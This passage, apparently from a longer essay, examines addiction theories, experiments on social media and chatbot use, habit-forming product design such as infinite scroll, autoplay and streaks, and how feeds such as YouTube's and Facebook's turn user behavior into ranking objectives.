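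The early evidence came from rats' facial reactions to taste. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar. In 2003, Peciña and colleagues tested the reverse in mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual at their synapses. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer distractions than normal mice, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it than normal mice did.

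Evidence from people is scarcer. In a 1991 experiment, Lamb and colleagues let five men with histories of heroin use press a lever thousands of times to earn an injection. The men worked for a low dose of morphine but not for a placebo, although they reported no effects from that dose. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have also started gambling compulsively after taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors.

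These findings show that effort isn't always a good measure of pleasure, but they don't show how often it is a poor measure in ordinary life. Someone who works hard for a thing usually likes it. The findings also don't show that "wanting" is irresistible, since a person can feel a strong urge and not act on it.

### Disease or choice

Many scientists go further and call addiction a brain disease. Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued for this view in *Addiction Is a Brain Disease, and It Matters* (1997). In a 2016 review, Nora Volkow, George Koob and Thomas McLellan described three changes in the brain: stronger responses to drug cues; weaker responses to ordinary pleasures and more stress; and weakened self-control in the prefrontal cortex. On this view, continued use is partly a symptom of the disease, and blaming people for it is unfair and unhelpful.

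The psychologist Gene Heyman disputes the view that addiction is compulsive. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he argues that behavior is voluntary if its consequences can change it. Money can persuade people to wink, for example, but not to stop a reflexive blink. By that test, drug use looks voluntary. A large American survey that Lopez-Quintero and colleagues analyzed in 2011 implied that half of people who became dependent on cocaine had recovered within about 5 years, compared with 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. Most addicts who quit do so without treatment, often because of work, money or family.

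Treatment trials provide more direct evidence. In contingency management, patients earn rewards for drug-free urine samples. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) randomly assigned 40 people dependent on cocaine to counseling with or without vouchers that they could exchange for goods. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24-week program, compared with 40% in the group without vouchers. The longest period of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6.0 weeks without.

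Heyman thinks an addict may choose the best option each day and still end up with a life she likes less than one without the drug, so he doesn't conclude that heavy use is good for people. On any given day, a drink is more attractive than staying sober, because a single sober day does little to repair a marriage.

Defenders of the disease view reply that surveys include many mild cases, that people recover from plenty of diseases without treatment, and that control can be impaired without being absent. The last point seems right, and it narrows the dispute. The voucher trial shows that many addicts can abstain when they have a good enough reason that day. It doesn't show that abstaining is easy for them or that they could do it whenever a cue appeared, and many patients with vouchers still relapsed.

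The philosopher Hanna Pickard asks instead why people keep using drugs that are ruining their lives. She thinks the reasons differ from person to person. Some people use drugs to relieve misery and have few other ways to do so, some deny that the drug is causing their problems, and some hate themselves too much to care. In *Addiction and the Self* (2021), she adds that some people may see being an addict as part of who they are, so quitting would leave them without an identity. Her recent book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, takes its title from experiments on caged animals. Rats in a bare cage will take a great deal of cocaine, but when Lenoir and colleagues (2007) offered rats a choice between cocaine and sweetened water, 94% preferred the water. Heavy use can therefore reflect a lack of alternatives as much as the appeal of the drug.

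### Willing and unwilling addicts

Whether someone can resist a desire is a separate question from whether they want to have it. Harry Frankfurt drew this distinction in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), using three addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so when he gives in to the craving, he feels that a force other than himself has moved him. The willing addict is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

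All three take the drug, and might take the same amount. The willing addict's approval doesn't give him control, since he would take the drug even if he disapproved. A rational addict need not be a willing one, since she may wish she had never started and still judge that quitting now would do her more harm than good.

Endorsement can mislead too. A willing addict may be in denial about the harm, and an unwilling one may be ashamed of a habit that does him little harm. But a designer who wants to respect a user's own view of her life needs to know whether the user endorses her desire, and won't learn this from how much she uses.

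More than one of these accounts can be true of the same person, and an AI system would need to respond differently to each.

| Account | What heavy use reveals | What an AI meant to serve the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | She expects the benefits to outweigh the later costs | Inform her accurately about the costs, then supply what she chooses |
| Present bias | What she wants now, which may differ from her plan | Let her set limits in advance that are hard to undo on impulse |
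| Cue-triggered mistakes | Partly how many cues she has met | Remove cues, and give more weight to choices she makes away from them |
| "Wanting" without "liking" | How strong the pull is, but not how much she enjoys it | Find out whether she enjoys it before offering more |
| Brain disease | Possibly a symptom of impaired control | Stop promoting use and help her find treatment |
| Disorder of choice | What seems best to her today, given her alternatives | Learn what the use does for her and help her find better options |

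## Whether heavy phone and social media use shows what people want

Researchers couldn't tell from cigarette sales data which theory of addiction is right, partly because they didn't know when smokers had heard about a price rise or how much they had planned to smoke. With phones, researchers can learn both. They can record every minute of use with an app, offer some people money to cut down, announce the offer weeks ahead, and ask everyone to predict how much they will use their phones.

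Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran such an experiment in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media, and had them install a tracking app on their Android phones. The study ran from March to July 2020 and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 333 minutes of screen time a day, including 153 minutes on these six. Like Gruber and Köszegi, the economists treat addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems.

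### Paying people to use their phones less

A random quarter of the participants learned that they would receive a bonus worth $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use. The bonus would start in three weeks and last for three more. During that period, they used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a drop of 39%. So they valued much of that time at less than $2.50 an hour.

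After the payments stopped, participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the following three weeks. If past use had no effect on demand, their use should have returned to its earlier level immediately. Habit is the obvious explanation, though some people may instead have learned that they didn't miss the apps much, or lost touch with friends on them.

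A rational addict would start cutting down as soon as she heard about the bonus, just as she would for an announced price rise. The participants understood their habits well enough to do this, since they correctly predicted that the bonus would reduce their use and that the reduction would last. But in the second half of the waiting period they cut back by only about 2 minutes a day, while the model predicts 16 for people who fully account for their habits. The pregnant smokers in Gruber and Köszegi's study, who cut down before a tax took effect, seem to have acted with more foresight.

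The economists also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes took effect the next day, and most users could get around a limit only after a delay, if at all. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% had limits strict enough to matter in the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access, whereas almost nobody in the Greek-letter experiment would pay for commitment. However, participants had received guidance on setting limits during the surveys, and they spent roughly half of the time they saved on other apps.

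### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

The study's best-known result is an estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. The estimate comes from a model and combines the results of the bonus and the limits.

The bonus of $2.50 an hour led people to cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have. The economists treat this $1.09 as the strength of temptation, meaning how much more an hour of use seems worth in the moment than it did beforehand.

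Habit then increases the effect. In the model, a share ρ of the habit carries over from one three-week period to the next, and each unit of habit adds λ units of use. The estimates are 0.30 for ρ and 1.15 for λ. When use is steady, each minute of it sustains another λρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, or about 0.49. Removing temptation for good would therefore reduce use by

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

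which is 31% of 153.

The fall of 16% is better supported than the estimate of 31%, because the experiment measured it directly. If the model were right about habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and people often overrode them, so the estimate is too low. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of a pandemic. A 2026 summary from the Hamilton Project attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction, but it relies on the same experiment.

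Even if the 31% estimate is right, people would have chosen more than two-thirds of their use in advance. The effect of temptation also varies widely between people. In the model, it adds less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When the study began, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. A company that counted every minute as wanted would be roughly right about many of its users but would greatly overestimate how much use a minority wanted.

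### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Some experiments remove an app completely instead of limiting its use. In a 2020 study, Allcott and Gentzkow, with Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer, paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median participant wanted about $100 to do so. Yet deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Afterward, the people who had deactivated Facebook used it less than the control group and valued it less. They may have somewhat overvalued Facebook at first, or the month away may have weakened their habit.

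Later work supports the high valuations. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) asked 19,923 American users how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform for a month, and followed through with some of them. The averages ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. Personal connections accounted for only 8.1–23.7% of the value.

The gains in well-being look smaller in newer research. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers paid some users to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one. They combined users' reports of how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious into an index of emotional state. The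 longer break improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, though the Instagram result was not statistically significant after adjustment for the many outcomes tested. Psychological interventions improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

Tracking data help explain why the effects were so small. People who left Instagram shifted all of the time they saved to other phone apps, and people who left Facebook shifted most of it. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps more than with life offline.

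Some recent studies report much larger benefits. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 young adults who chose to take a week off social media reported a 24.8% reduction in symptoms of depression and a 16.1% reduction in anxiety. But Newser's *Brief Social Media 'Detox' Can Improve Mental Health* points out that the study had no control group, so participants may have felt better partly because they expected to. The study therefore does little to change the conclusions from the randomized trials.

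A person can reasonably want $100 to give up something that slightly worsens their mood, because people also use Facebook to hear about events, sell furniture and follow the news. Questions about happiness and anxiety don't fully measure those benefits. The trials also leave out the keenest users, since the 2025 study enrolled only people who would deactivate for $25 a week. Still, the results show that neither the time someone spends on a product nor the price they ask to give it up reliably measures how it makes them feel.

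### Two weeks without a chatbot

Researchers have begun to run the same kind of experiment with AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty such assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity. Compared with those who stopped for one day, those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. Their general emotional state did not change. In written answers, 7.7% said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

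Someone who asks a chatbot for help probably wants a quick answer, but she may not notice that she is also giving up a conversation with a colleague. Her choice is therefore poor evidence that she preferred to skip that conversation. Heavier daily users didn't benefit more from the break, which suggests that the amount of use is also a poor guide to who is worse off because of it.

Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had taken the longer break were still less lonely, and they said they were using AI less than the control group. But the ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference in use. A company looking only at those records would have had little reason to think the break had changed anything.

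### Users who would pay for everyone to quit

In each of these studies, a participant stops using a product while her friends keep using it. Felton (2026) argues that such experiments therefore can't test critics' main complaint, which is about what happened when nearly all American teenagers adopted social media.

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students in the summer of 2023 to put a monetary value on going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under three conditions. The choices involved real money, though only a few students could be selected to have theirs carried out. The final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

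| Condition | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She quits alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She quits after other participating students are also asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On average, students who used TikTok or Instagram would need to be paid to quit alone but would pay to have everyone quit. Among TikTok users, 60% would give up at least some money for this, as would 46% of Instagram users. Students who didn't use TikTok would pay even more to get it off their campus, an average of $65.

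A student's use of TikTok can show how much she prefers using it to missing out, but not whether she is glad it exists. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user and she would pay $24 to have that campus, then using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would also need $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. She is better off using the app than quitting alone, so she uses it every day. But if using TikTok were worth $100 to her and being the only one without it were worth $45, the gap would still be $55 and she would behave the same way.

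This can happen even if she isn't weak-willed or addicted. Setting herself a time limit won't solve it either, because her problem is what other people do. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they still used a platform they wished away, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Companies can therefore increase use without improving the product, by making life worse for people who don't have it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows texts from Android phones in green bubbles so that everyone can see who doesn't own one.

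The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether the students just disliked technology companies or disapproved of how much time other people spend on their phones. Students wanted to keep these apps even if everyone else would lose them too, so a general dislike of phones is unlikely to explain the result.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The researchers told students that a campus-wide shutdown would happen only if two-thirds of their university signed up, and no university reached that threshold. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The Instagram result is also weak, since the median user would have wanted to be paid $10 to accept a shutdown. When the researchers asked a simpler hypothetical question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would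 prefer a world without it, compared with the 60% who would pay to have it gone from campus. The *American Economic Review* published the study in December 2025, and the researchers' 2026 policy summary, *Product market traps in social media*, repeats the TikTok figures without adding a new experiment. The study is strong evidence that such traps can exist, but much weaker evidence of how many users are in one.

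It also doesn't fit well with the deactivation trials. If quitting alone were as bad as the students expected, people who quit in the trials should have felt worse, but on average they felt slightly better. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that students may misjudge how left out they would be. The trials suggest that some do, although the participants were older than the students and the trials didn't include TikTok.

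### Habit, addiction and the effect of the label

Some psychologists think "addiction" is the wrong word for most heavy use. A habit is something a person does automatically in response to a cue, such as picking up the phone whenever she sits down on the bus. Addiction also involves cravings, withdrawal, loss of control, and continued use despite serious harm. Someone with a strong habit may use an app for hours and have none of these symptoms.

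Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) compared how addicted Instagram users think they are with the symptoms they report. According to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*, they studied 1,204 American adults in two samples. While 18% agreed at least partly that they were addicted, only about 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. People who used Instagram more often tended to have stronger habits, but frequency alone didn't show who was at risk.

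Anderson and Wood blame the news media for some of this overestimation. Over three years, they counted 4,383 American articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit." They also found that seeing oneself as addicted makes self-control harder and increases guilt, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). Nature Asia's summary of the research (2025) adds that users blamed themselves and the platform more for their excessive use.

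The World Health Organization lists gaming disorder in ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes that, as of 2023, neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5-TR, the American psychiatric manual, listed social media addiction. The lack of a diagnosis doesn't show that nobody has the problem, since psychiatrists may still be arguing over how to define it.

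Estimates of how common addiction is depend heavily on where that line is drawn. In *Digital Addiction*, 84% of participants often or always had at least one of seven milder signs, such as using their phones for longer than they intended. For nine more serious signs, including withdrawal and relapse, the figure was 41%. Both are far above Anderson and Wood's 2%, partly because a single frequent symptom is a much lower bar than a clinical pattern. The 31% estimate is a share of minutes, not of users, and it includes ordinary lapses by people whom no doctor would diagnose with addiction.

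Anderson and Wood's findings weaken the claim that most heavy users are ill, but they don't make heavy use better evidence of what people want. Someone who opens Instagram automatically at every bus stop hasn't compared it with looking out of the window. The distinction between habit and addiction matters more for deciding how to help her. In *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media study finds*, Ahene reports that the researchers recommend removing triggers, turning off notifications and practicing substitute activities rather than relying on willpower. An assistant that noticed her pattern could offer to silence the notifications, but telling her she was addicted would probably do her a disservice.

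## How products are designed to form habits

Product designers have spent decades learning how to create habits like opening Instagram at every bus stop.

Companies compete for people's attention, which the economist Herbert Simon described as scarce. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist (2015) quotes, he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Simon was discussing how to design organizations, but his point also applies to social media. When people have more videos available than they could ever watch, a company can only gain their attention at the expense of something else.

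### Fogg's model and Eyal's hook

In the 1990s, B. J. Fogg began studying "computers as persuasive technologies" at Stanford, where he ran the Persuasive Technology Lab, now the Behavior Design Lab. He named the field captology. *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009) introduced his model, in which a person does something only if she is motivated enough, is able to do it, and gets a prompt, all at the same moment. The Behavioral Scientist's *The Fogg Behavior Model* adds that making a behavior easier almost always works better than trying to increase motivation. A designer can therefore get people to do something more often without making them want it more.

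In *Hooked* (2014), the entrepreneur and writer Nir Eyal built on Fogg's model to explain how using a product becomes a habit. His "hook" has four steps: a trigger, an action, a variable reward, and an investment that makes the user more likely to return.

Suppose a photo app notifies a woman that a friend liked her photo. In Fogg's model, the notification is the prompt, her curiosity is the motivation, and she has the ability to respond because it takes one tap. If her phone is in another room, she doesn't respond. In Eyal's model, the notification is the trigger and the tap is the action. The reward varies because she may find a warm comment or only the like. She then invests effort by replying or posting another photo, which leads to more notifications. Eyal expects that after enough rounds, boredom or loneliness will become the trigger, and she will open the app without a notification.

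Fogg's model explains a single act, while Eyal's explains why she repeats it. Neither requires her to be glad afterward.

### Unpredictable rewards

Eyal's third step draws on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments with animals. On a ratio schedule, an animal earns food by pressing a lever a certain number of times. On an interval schedule, it earns food with the first press after a certain time has passed. When the number or time is fixed, animals tend to pause after each reward. When it varies, they press more steadily, and they usually press fastest on variable ratio schedules.

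Unpredictable rewards also make behavior more persistent. Suppose one rat gets food on every tenth press, while another has a 10% chance of food on each press. If the food stops, the first rat can detect the change after ten presses. The second has about a 12% chance of getting no food in 20 presses even when nothing has changed, so it has less reason to give up.

Slot machines also pay out unpredictably. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll studied machine gambling in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the heavy players she interviewed said they played less to win than to stay in a state they called the "machine zone", where they lost track of time, money and their worries. Designers helped keep them there with fast play, comfortable seats and frequent small payouts, and casinos tracked how long they played, or their "time on device". In her account, unpredictable rewards are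 only part of what keeps people playing.

Swiping through a feed resembles playing a slot machine, since any swipe may bring up something good. Checking for likes is closer to an interval schedule, because likes arrive whether or not the user checks. Checking twice as often therefore won't double them.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people learn from likes as animals learn from food. In its model, a user keeps a running estimate of the rate at which she earns likes. She weighs the effort of posting again soon against the likes she would miss by waiting, so she posts faster when likes are plentiful. The data covered more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better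 than a constant average rate did. The gap between their posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated rate of likes was high.

Likes and posts might rise together for other reasons, such as an eventful holiday. The researchers therefore had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes, and gave each post 0–9 likes in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. The likes were equally unpredictable in both halves, so the experiment didn't test whether unpredictability affects posting.

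In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) found that a reward-learning model fit posting behavior better when it included habit, the tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. Among the 2,696 Twitter users they studied, habit had a larger influence on those who posted more often. They found no significant relationship between well-being and either reward learning or habit.

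There is good evidence that likes have a modest effect on when people post, but much weaker evidence that feeds keep people scrolling the way slot machines keep people gambling. To test the slot machine comparison, researchers would have to vary how unpredictable a feed is without changing its average quality, which neither team did.

### Removing the points where people stop

With **infinite scroll**, users no longer decide at the bottom of each page whether to load another. Aza Raskin, who designed an early version, later regretted it. He wrote in a 2019 tweet, quoted in *Infinite scroll is a lot more than just a simple UX*, that making something easy to use "does not mean best for the user or humanity."

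Researchers have tried restoring stopping points. In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), 72 people used an app that showed a pop-up after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. *Can't Stop* (2026), a similar study of 104 people, cites earlier work in which users took an average of 3 minutes 31 seconds to stop after a pop-up. Since everyone who scrolled for 15 minutes saw a pop-up, these studies can't show how many people would have stopped without it.

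In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) had 20 people use TikTok with a "load more" button that appeared after a fixed number of videos. Their average score for sense of control rose from 4.56 to 4.75, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers ended every session themselves, so they couldn't measure whether the button made people leave sooner. How much time infinite scroll adds remains unclear.

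Adding friction between posts can increase the time people spend on a feed. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), people who faced this friction took an average of 8.67 minutes to get through a feed that others finished in 3.33. Most thought the friction helped them pay attention and remember more, but they were reluctant to use it.

Reminders inside a feed can also backfire. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a platform that showed randomly chosen users videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. The researchers think that the campaign revealed an unmet demand for celebrity videos and that the ranking algorithm then showed users more of them.

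**Autoplay** makes continued viewing the default. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer acts. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 38 regular viewers to turn autoplay off and 38 to leave it on for 10 to 17 days, then analyzed their Netflix records. Turning it off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the control group and shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes. Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because participants knew they were in a study about Netflix, but it rose less without autoplay. This is direct evidence that autoplay increases viewing, though the study was small and short.

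It is harder to say which group watched the amount they wanted. Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of their time on Netflix, although 62% did not like episodes to play automatically. Afterward, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant said that pressing the button three times made it obvious they were on their third episode.

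The TikTok participants also felt more in control when they had to tap to play each video, with an average score of 5.25. But they preferred the less disruptive "load more" button, and one said they opened the app to be carried along.

### Creating reasons to come back

**Notifications** prompt people who are doing something else to decide whether to open the app. Sending more of them doesn't always help the company. In a year-long experiment, Facebook sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that these users spent less time on Facebook at first but more than the control group after a year. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes Facebook's data scientists as saying that satisfaction rose too. A short A/B test would have favored sending more notifications because it would have measured only the initial drop in use.

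Other companies have had similar results. Instagram reduced notifications by sending only those most likely to change what users did, and Meta (2022) reported no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a production experiment in which the best-performing system sent fewer notifications and had more daily users. Many people may check these apps out of habit, whether or not they get a notification.

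People rarely change their notification settings, so leaving notifications on isn't good evidence that they want them. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), participants went 24 hours without notifications. Afterward, some silenced group chats or every app except messengers, and two planned to keep notifications off permanently.

**Streaks** count how many days in a row someone has used a product, and missing a day resets the count to zero. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed its streak counters without warning in May 2016. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) examined the activity of 433,138 developers around that date. Many abandoned long streaks, weekend activity fell, and days with a single contribution became less common. Some developers had apparently been working on days off, or making token contributions, to keep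 their streaks going. Everyone lost the counters at once, so there was no control group, but the sudden change makes coincidence unlikely.

**Visible like counts** give people a score to check and a reason to think about what will get likes before they post. The meme experiment measured the effect of getting more likes, so it doesn't show what would happen if an app hid the counts. Instagram began testing hidden counts in 2019 and gave users the option to hide them in 2021.

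### Critics and defenders within the industry

Some of the earliest criticism came from within captology. In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999), Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed that designers should never persuade people to do something unless they would accept the same persuasion themselves. Eyal later advised designers to ask whether they would use the product and whether it improves users' lives. Both tests are sensible, but a designer who loves her own product can easily pass them.

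Tristan Harris, who studied with Fogg and later worked at Google as a design ethicist, urged his colleagues in a 2013 presentation to respect users' attention. He later compared checking a phone to playing a slot machine and argued that companies shape people's choices by controlling which options they see. James Williams, a former Google strategist, argued in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that many products are designed to serve goals their users don't share, like a navigation system that takes a driver to the wrong place. He thought the deepest harm was to people's ability to decide what is worth wanting. If he is right, asking users what they want would not fully solve the problem.

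Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, used to compare social media to chocolate, which is pleasant but easy to overdo. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), he says infinite scroll and autoplay are more like a grocer who delivers more chocolate whenever you run low. But when he tried chronological order on his own Facebook feed, he found it boring and switched back.

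Defenders reply that the same techniques help people do things they already want to do. In *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (2023), a contest with a leaderboard and prizes led students to complete 45% more stories in a learning app, and a small part of the gain remained four weeks after the contest ended. After a year, the exercise app in *Online Actions with Offline Impact* (2016) had kept 28.0% of users who joined its social network, compared with 24.0% of similar users who hadn't, though the joiners may already have been keener. *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions* (2026) describes an activity tracker whose designers wrote 91 messages so that users would keep finding something new, a variable reward for checking their exercise.

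Savings plans can use the same principle as autoplay. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi (2004) designed one in which employees agreed to put part of each future raise into their pensions, and the increases continued unless they opted out. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months.

Designs meant to help users can still work against them. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) reports that some users of the language app Duolingo said chasing badges and leaderboard places had totally disrupted their learning. But the defenders are right that the techniques can serve people's own goals. In their best examples, the evidence for those goals is separate from the behavior that the design increases. The employees had signed up to save more, so nobody had to infer that they wanted to from their failure to opt out.

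### How design weakens the evidence

If a design changes how often people do something without changing how much they value it, the behavior becomes weaker evidence of what they want.

Suppose half of an app's viewers want another episode. Without autoplay, 90% of them watch it, as do 20% of those who don't want it, so 82% of the people who keep watching wanted to. Autoplay might raise the 90% to 98% and the 20% to 60%. More people now keep watching, but only 62% of them wanted to. Among people who stop, the share who didn't want another episode rises from 89% to 95%, so stopping becomes better evidence of what viewers want.

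People's behavior without autoplay doesn't necessarily show what they really want either, because having to find the remote may stop someone who would have enjoyed another episode. Designs can also change what people value. For example, someone who started running to protect a streak may come to love running.

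## How companies turn behavior into an objective

A ranking system picks the video that autoplay plays next. It gives each candidate a score, which companies build from predictions of what the user will do.

### From a log to a ranked feed

Most large feeds work in roughly the same way. When someone opens the app, the software:

1. gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts she follows and popular posts from strangers;
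2. predicts the probability that she will take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it or commenting;
3. multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results;
4. sorts the posts by score and shows her the top ones;
5. logs what she does;
6. uses the log to retrain the model that makes the predictions.

The score in step 3 is

score = Σ wₖP(actionₖ)

where wₖ is the weight of action k and the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a reshare 30. Post A is a photo of a friend's new kitchen, and post B is a complaint about local parking. The model gives A a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 0.5% of a reshare. For B, the chances are 5%, 3% and 1%.

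A = 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.40

B = 1 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.03 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.80

The complaint ranks first, although she is only half as likely to like it as the kitchen. If all three weights were 1, the kitchen would rank first, with a score of 0.115 against 0.09 for the complaint. The predictions are the same with both sets of weights, so the order depends on someone's judgment of how much a comment is worth compared with a like. The formula also ignores why she comments, so a furious reply counts as much as a kind one.

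Companies don't have a reliable way to choose the weights. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven major platforms. They report that companies often want the weights that bring the most users back over the long run, but that finding them would take many large, slow experiments, and that there is no consensus on how to do it.

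They also point out that "maximizing" a metric can mean four things. A metric can be a goal for the whole company, such as daily users. It can be a team's goal over 6–12 months, which the team measures against a holdout group that doesn't get its new features. The company can use it to decide whether to launch a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks. Or it can be a term in the ranking formula. A company can therefore stop using watch time as a goal for its teams and still rank videos by it.

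### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a TV show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match, and each click would make YouTube more likely to recommend those videos.

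In March 2012, YouTube made watch time the leading signal in its recommendation system. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to a history of the system that YouTube published in 2021, but the company kept the change. In another post, YouTube explained that the system now favored videos that led people to watch more overall, including whatever they watched next. It said that more watching was a sign of happier viewers and also created more opportunities for revenue.

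The engineer who wrote the 2021 history was less sure about the link between watching and happiness. He admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube had therefore begun asking viewers to rate videos, and counted time as "valued watchtime" only if they gave the video four or five stars. Since most people don't answer, a model predicts the ratings they would have given. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had focused recommendations on satisfaction since 2016, although one of its two newer internal metrics was still total time on the site.

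Star ratings help filter out videos that people regret clicking on. They are less useful for detecting when people regret how long they watched, because someone who watched twelve videos after dinner might give the last one four stars and still wish she had gone to bed.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook moved away from time spent as an objective. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would favor posts that inspire "back-and-forth discussion", especially among friends and family. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but expected that time to be more valuable.

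Facebook had another motive, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The documents showed that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually leave. Facebook's new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave 1 point for a like and 5 for an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation. A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

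Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook gave reactions, including both the heart and the angry face, five times the value of a like because a reaction suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

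Data scientists on staff soon noticed problems with public content, writing that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares." The head of BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that it had gone from 50% negative posts to 80% because of the new algorithm.

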